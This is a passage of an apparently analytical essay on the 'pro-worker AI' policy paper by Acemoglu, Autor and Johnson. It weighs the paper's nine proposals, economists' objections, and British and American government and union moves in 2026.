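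They introduce their claim about AGI with the words "we suspect". OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the ambition to replace workers is on record. But evidence is lacking that the same engineers would otherwise have built tools that create tasks. A company that expects machines to learn any new task quickly may be making a forecast rather than following an ideology. The authors consider this explanation but doubt it because they think AGI is distant. That reply is weaker now than it was in February, because the length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every few months over the past year.

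If ideology is the problem, governments have few ways to correct it. According to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap* (2026), Acemoglu said at the paper's launch that government could not do the job alone and that industry researchers would have to change their priorities.

### The nine proposals

Gans calls the paper's recommendations a "laundry list" of unobjectionable policies with no obvious connection to a market failure. Matching each proposal with the problem it might solve shows that he is right about some of them.

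| Proposal | Problem it answers | New tasks | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-worker AI in health care and education | Public spending there has no such aim | Could create them | Little effect |
| AI expertise in government | Officials cannot carry out the other proposals | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Research grants | Companies' focus on automation (suspected) | Could create them | Little effect |
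| Prize competitions | Subsidies may protect weak firms | Depends on what the prize rewards | Depends on what the prize rewards |
| Equal taxes on labour and machines | Tax bias (documented) | No direct effect | Slows it |
| Antitrust | Path dependence (suspected) | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Worker voice | Automation of premium jobs (documented), surveillance | Uncertain | Could slow it or speed it up |
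| Protection of expertise | Companies use workers' know-how without paying | Little effect | Slows it |
| Looser licensing | Rules that protect incumbents (documented) | None; it levels expertise | Uncertain |

Only the proposals on health and education and on grants aim fairly directly at new tasks. Federal agencies spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. The grants proposal would direct some of this money to research on how AI can support a person's decisions, because some combinations of people and AI do better than either alone and others do worse. Government has lost ground to industry in AI research, with companies hiring nearly 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Better collaboration between people and AI may also only speed up existing tasks, which is good for output but has an uncertain effect on pay.

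Government subsidies can keep bad ideas alive, so the authors suggest prize competitions like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. These competitions reward results instead of paying for a product specified in advance. The authors note that China subsidises many firms, makes them compete and lets most of them fail, but they doubt that American politics would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

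Antitrust officials would look harder at mergers and predatory pricing, so that new companies could survive without selling to dominant ones. Those new companies might not prefer creating new tasks for workers, though, and some would use AI to automate existing tasks better.

A strong union raises its members' pay above what they could earn elsewhere, which gives a firm a reason to replace them. The authors cite evidence that firms close unionised plants and shift the work to non-union ones. A union that can bargain only over pay may therefore speed up automation, while one with a say over which machines the firm buys could slow it. The authors also want safety rules to limit surveillance. The call-centre company Teleperformance has used cameras in the homes of its Colombian staff, with software that reports people for eating at their desks.

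Of the proposals, protecting expertise comes closest to meeting Gans's demand, because it identifies something without a price. Companies train AI on articles, pictures and music without paying their creators, and increasingly on recordings of their own staff at work. *Workers and Machines*, a newsletter from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, reports that Meta planned to collect data on employees to train AI agents. After protests, Meta let employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions.

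Owning their expertise might not be enough to earn workers much. Suppose an employer needs recordings from 50 of its 100 call handlers to train a system that will replace them all. If one handler refuses, the employer can easily find another who accepts, so the price of a recording falls towards zero, even though the 100 together could have demanded a large payment. Workers would also need the right to bargain collectively over their expertise. Even then, ownership would make automation more expensive without creating new work, except perhaps by encouraging people to learn skills that a company cannot easily copy.

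### The strain over licensing

The proposal to loosen licensing works against the other proposals. AI may let nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do, and paralegals more of what lawyers do, but licensing laws often forbid it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners for decades. Research generally finds that licensing raises prices and has mixed effects at best on quality.

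Looser licensing is a levelling policy, so by the paper's own definition its effect on workers is ambiguous. Gans says that a doctor would not consider the change pro-worker.

Loosening licensing rules could either discourage or encourage automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo count licences among the sources of wage premiums, so looser rules would reduce the gain from replacing licence holders. But a licence can also prevent replacement altogether if the law requires a qualified person to do the work. A government that removed this requirement to help nurses might also allow machines to do the work.

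The best defence is that the authors want both more demand for expertise and fairer access to it, and that looser licensing serves the second aim. They would need to say so openly, because a doctors' association could otherwise use their definition to argue that keeping nurses out is a pro-worker policy.

### Objections about prediction, capture and competition

Gans thinks nobody can reliably predict what a tool will do to workers. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, adds two examples. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. Spreadsheets led to careers in financial analysis. Officials who had tried to protect tellers or bookkeepers might have blocked the change that created the new jobs. The article also argues, following the economist Friedrich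 Hayek, that businesses know far more than planners about what a technology can do in a particular place.

This is a strong objection to a government office that approves or rejects AI tools, and the paper's own hard cases, such as the patent-search software, support it. It has less force against equal taxes or collective bargaining, which require no forecasts about particular products. AEI itself also forecasts that AI will raise productivity and that higher wages will follow. The evidence on premium jobs shows that firms can adopt a machine that raises their profits but lowers total output, so the market outcome is not a neutral default.

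Officials can also avoid much of the prediction problem by judging tools after people have used them. They could fund small trials of several tools, track staff pay and tasks for a year or two, and expand the ones that worked. This is slower than setting a national strategy, and a tool that looked good in a trial may have different effects when everybody uses it. Autor himself spoke at the launch of "steering it modestly".

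Capture is harder to guard against. Once the "pro-worker" label brings money, established professions will claim it for tools that protect them, and software companies will apply it to products they already sell. The definition makes both claims easy, since almost any product can save time on one task and give somebody a new capability in another. The authors warn that incumbents will "erect barriers" against newcomers, but their remedy is for policymakers to watch the problem closely. Requiring published evidence on pay and staffing would be a better safeguard, because a company could not qualify by describing its intentions.

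If other countries automate anyway, their firms could undercut firms at home. This risk depends on how much of a firm's work a policy affects. A 10% automation tax raises an exporter's costs by at most about 10% of what the affected tasks would cost with machines. If those tasks make up 5% of total costs, the disadvantage is at most half a percent. If AI becomes able to do half of the firm's work and the tax covers all of it, the disadvantage could reach 5%, enough to lose many customers. So slowing automation costs exporters more as AI improves.

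This objection applies less to creating new tasks, because a firm with better products can sell more abroad. A small country is also limited because it mostly buys AI developed elsewhere. It can influence which tools its employers adopt and how they use them, but has little influence over what the largest AI companies build.

### Government as the customer

Health care and education avoid much of the trouble with competition, since patients and pupils mostly use services close to home. Government also has unusual influence over both sectors. In the United States, public insurance programmes paid 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Government therefore has to decide what to fund in these sectors, whether or not it has a view on AI.

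Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson give two examples of public money spreading a technology. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals payments for adopting electronic health records, with penalties for those that did not, and use rose from about 10% of hospitals to nearly all in less than a decade. A programme dating from 1996 subsidises internet connections for schools and libraries, and by 2021, 95% of public school classrooms had wifi.

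Both examples show that government can make institutions adopt a technology quickly. Neither aimed to make nurses' or teachers' skills more valuable, so they are weaker evidence that government can choose how a technology affects workers. It is also easy to check whether a hospital has electronic records, but hard to measure the value of a nurse's expertise.

Paying for a service may steer AI towards new tasks better than paying for software. Suppose Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid for nurses to spend 15 minutes a week per patient reviewing AI summaries of home-monitoring data for a million people with heart disease. That would take 250,000 hours of nursing a week, or about 6,250 full-time jobs. At $50 an hour it would cost $650 million a year, roughly 0.03% of what public programmes spend on health. The payment would create the task and give software companies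 a reason to build tools for it.

Medicare would still have to find out whether the reviews kept patients healthier. If they didn't, they would be make-work that took nurses away from more useful care. Once AI could do the reviews as well as a nurse, the programme would have to choose between saving the $650 million and keeping the jobs. Public insurers are under constant pressure to cut costs, so they have some of the same reasons to automate as private firms.

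### Who took up the idea in 2026

Britain has gone furthest in adopting the "pro-worker" label. Its technology secretary, Kendall (2026), promised a "pro-business and pro-worker" policy in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* in June, and said that workers should have a say in how employers introduce AI. She rejected a pause in AI development, arguing that it would leave the technology to people with other interests and values. The government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* describes its goal as "moving beyond automation and towards a pro-worker model of AI adoption".

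Most of the government's package of more than £200 million supports AI adoption of any kind, and companies could use much of it to automate. The package includes £100 million to match British companies with British AI suppliers and help the companies use AI, and the government says it aims for the fastest adoption in the G7. About £20 million goes to a partnership of unions and employers that will study how to redesign entry-level jobs, which is closer to the idea of new tasks.

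Simon Johnson, one of the leading advocates of pro-worker AI, chairs the judges of the Cabinet Office's *Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize* (2026), alongside the head of the insurer Admiral and the leader of the Prospect trade union. Nominations closed on 7 October, and the judges will choose three winners. The criteria include new roles and higher demand for human expertise, but also higher productivity, which a firm could also show by automating work. Applicants had to explain how they could prove the benefits to workers, so the judges will assess results rather than predictions. The prize would be a stricter test of the idea if a leading advocate were not chairing the judges.

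Johnson will also chair a new AI Economics Institute that tracks the effects of AI on jobs and growth. More than 30 companies, including BT, Rolls-Royce and Microsoft, have agreed to share information about how they use AI, according to the UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. If the data are good, they could begin to show how much workplace AI automates tasks and how much creates new ones, which Acemoglu and colleagues admit nobody yet knows.

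The press release also announces a joint statement with Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The statement commits the companies to working with the government on evidence-based policy and responsible development. As the release describes it, the statement contains no promise to build tools that create new tasks.

Unions have welcomed the government's language but want it to do more. After the summit, the TUC wrote that the government's messages were "starting to go in the right direction" and called for "robust action". Its newsletter that month reported a more tangible gain in South Korea, where 78,000 Samsung chip workers won 10.5% of the company's operating profits. That agreement shares the income from a technology without changing the technology's direction, and it may give Samsung more reason to automate by raising the workers' pay premium.

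American unions have likewise put bargaining power first. The union federation AFL-CIO had already launched a "Workers First Initiative on AI", and its technology institute is now producing policy briefs with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement. The first brief covers unemployment insurance and the safety net. The second, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, argues that workers need more power as employers introduce the technology. Both concern how workers cope with the AI that companies choose to build, and neither mainly aims to create new tasks.
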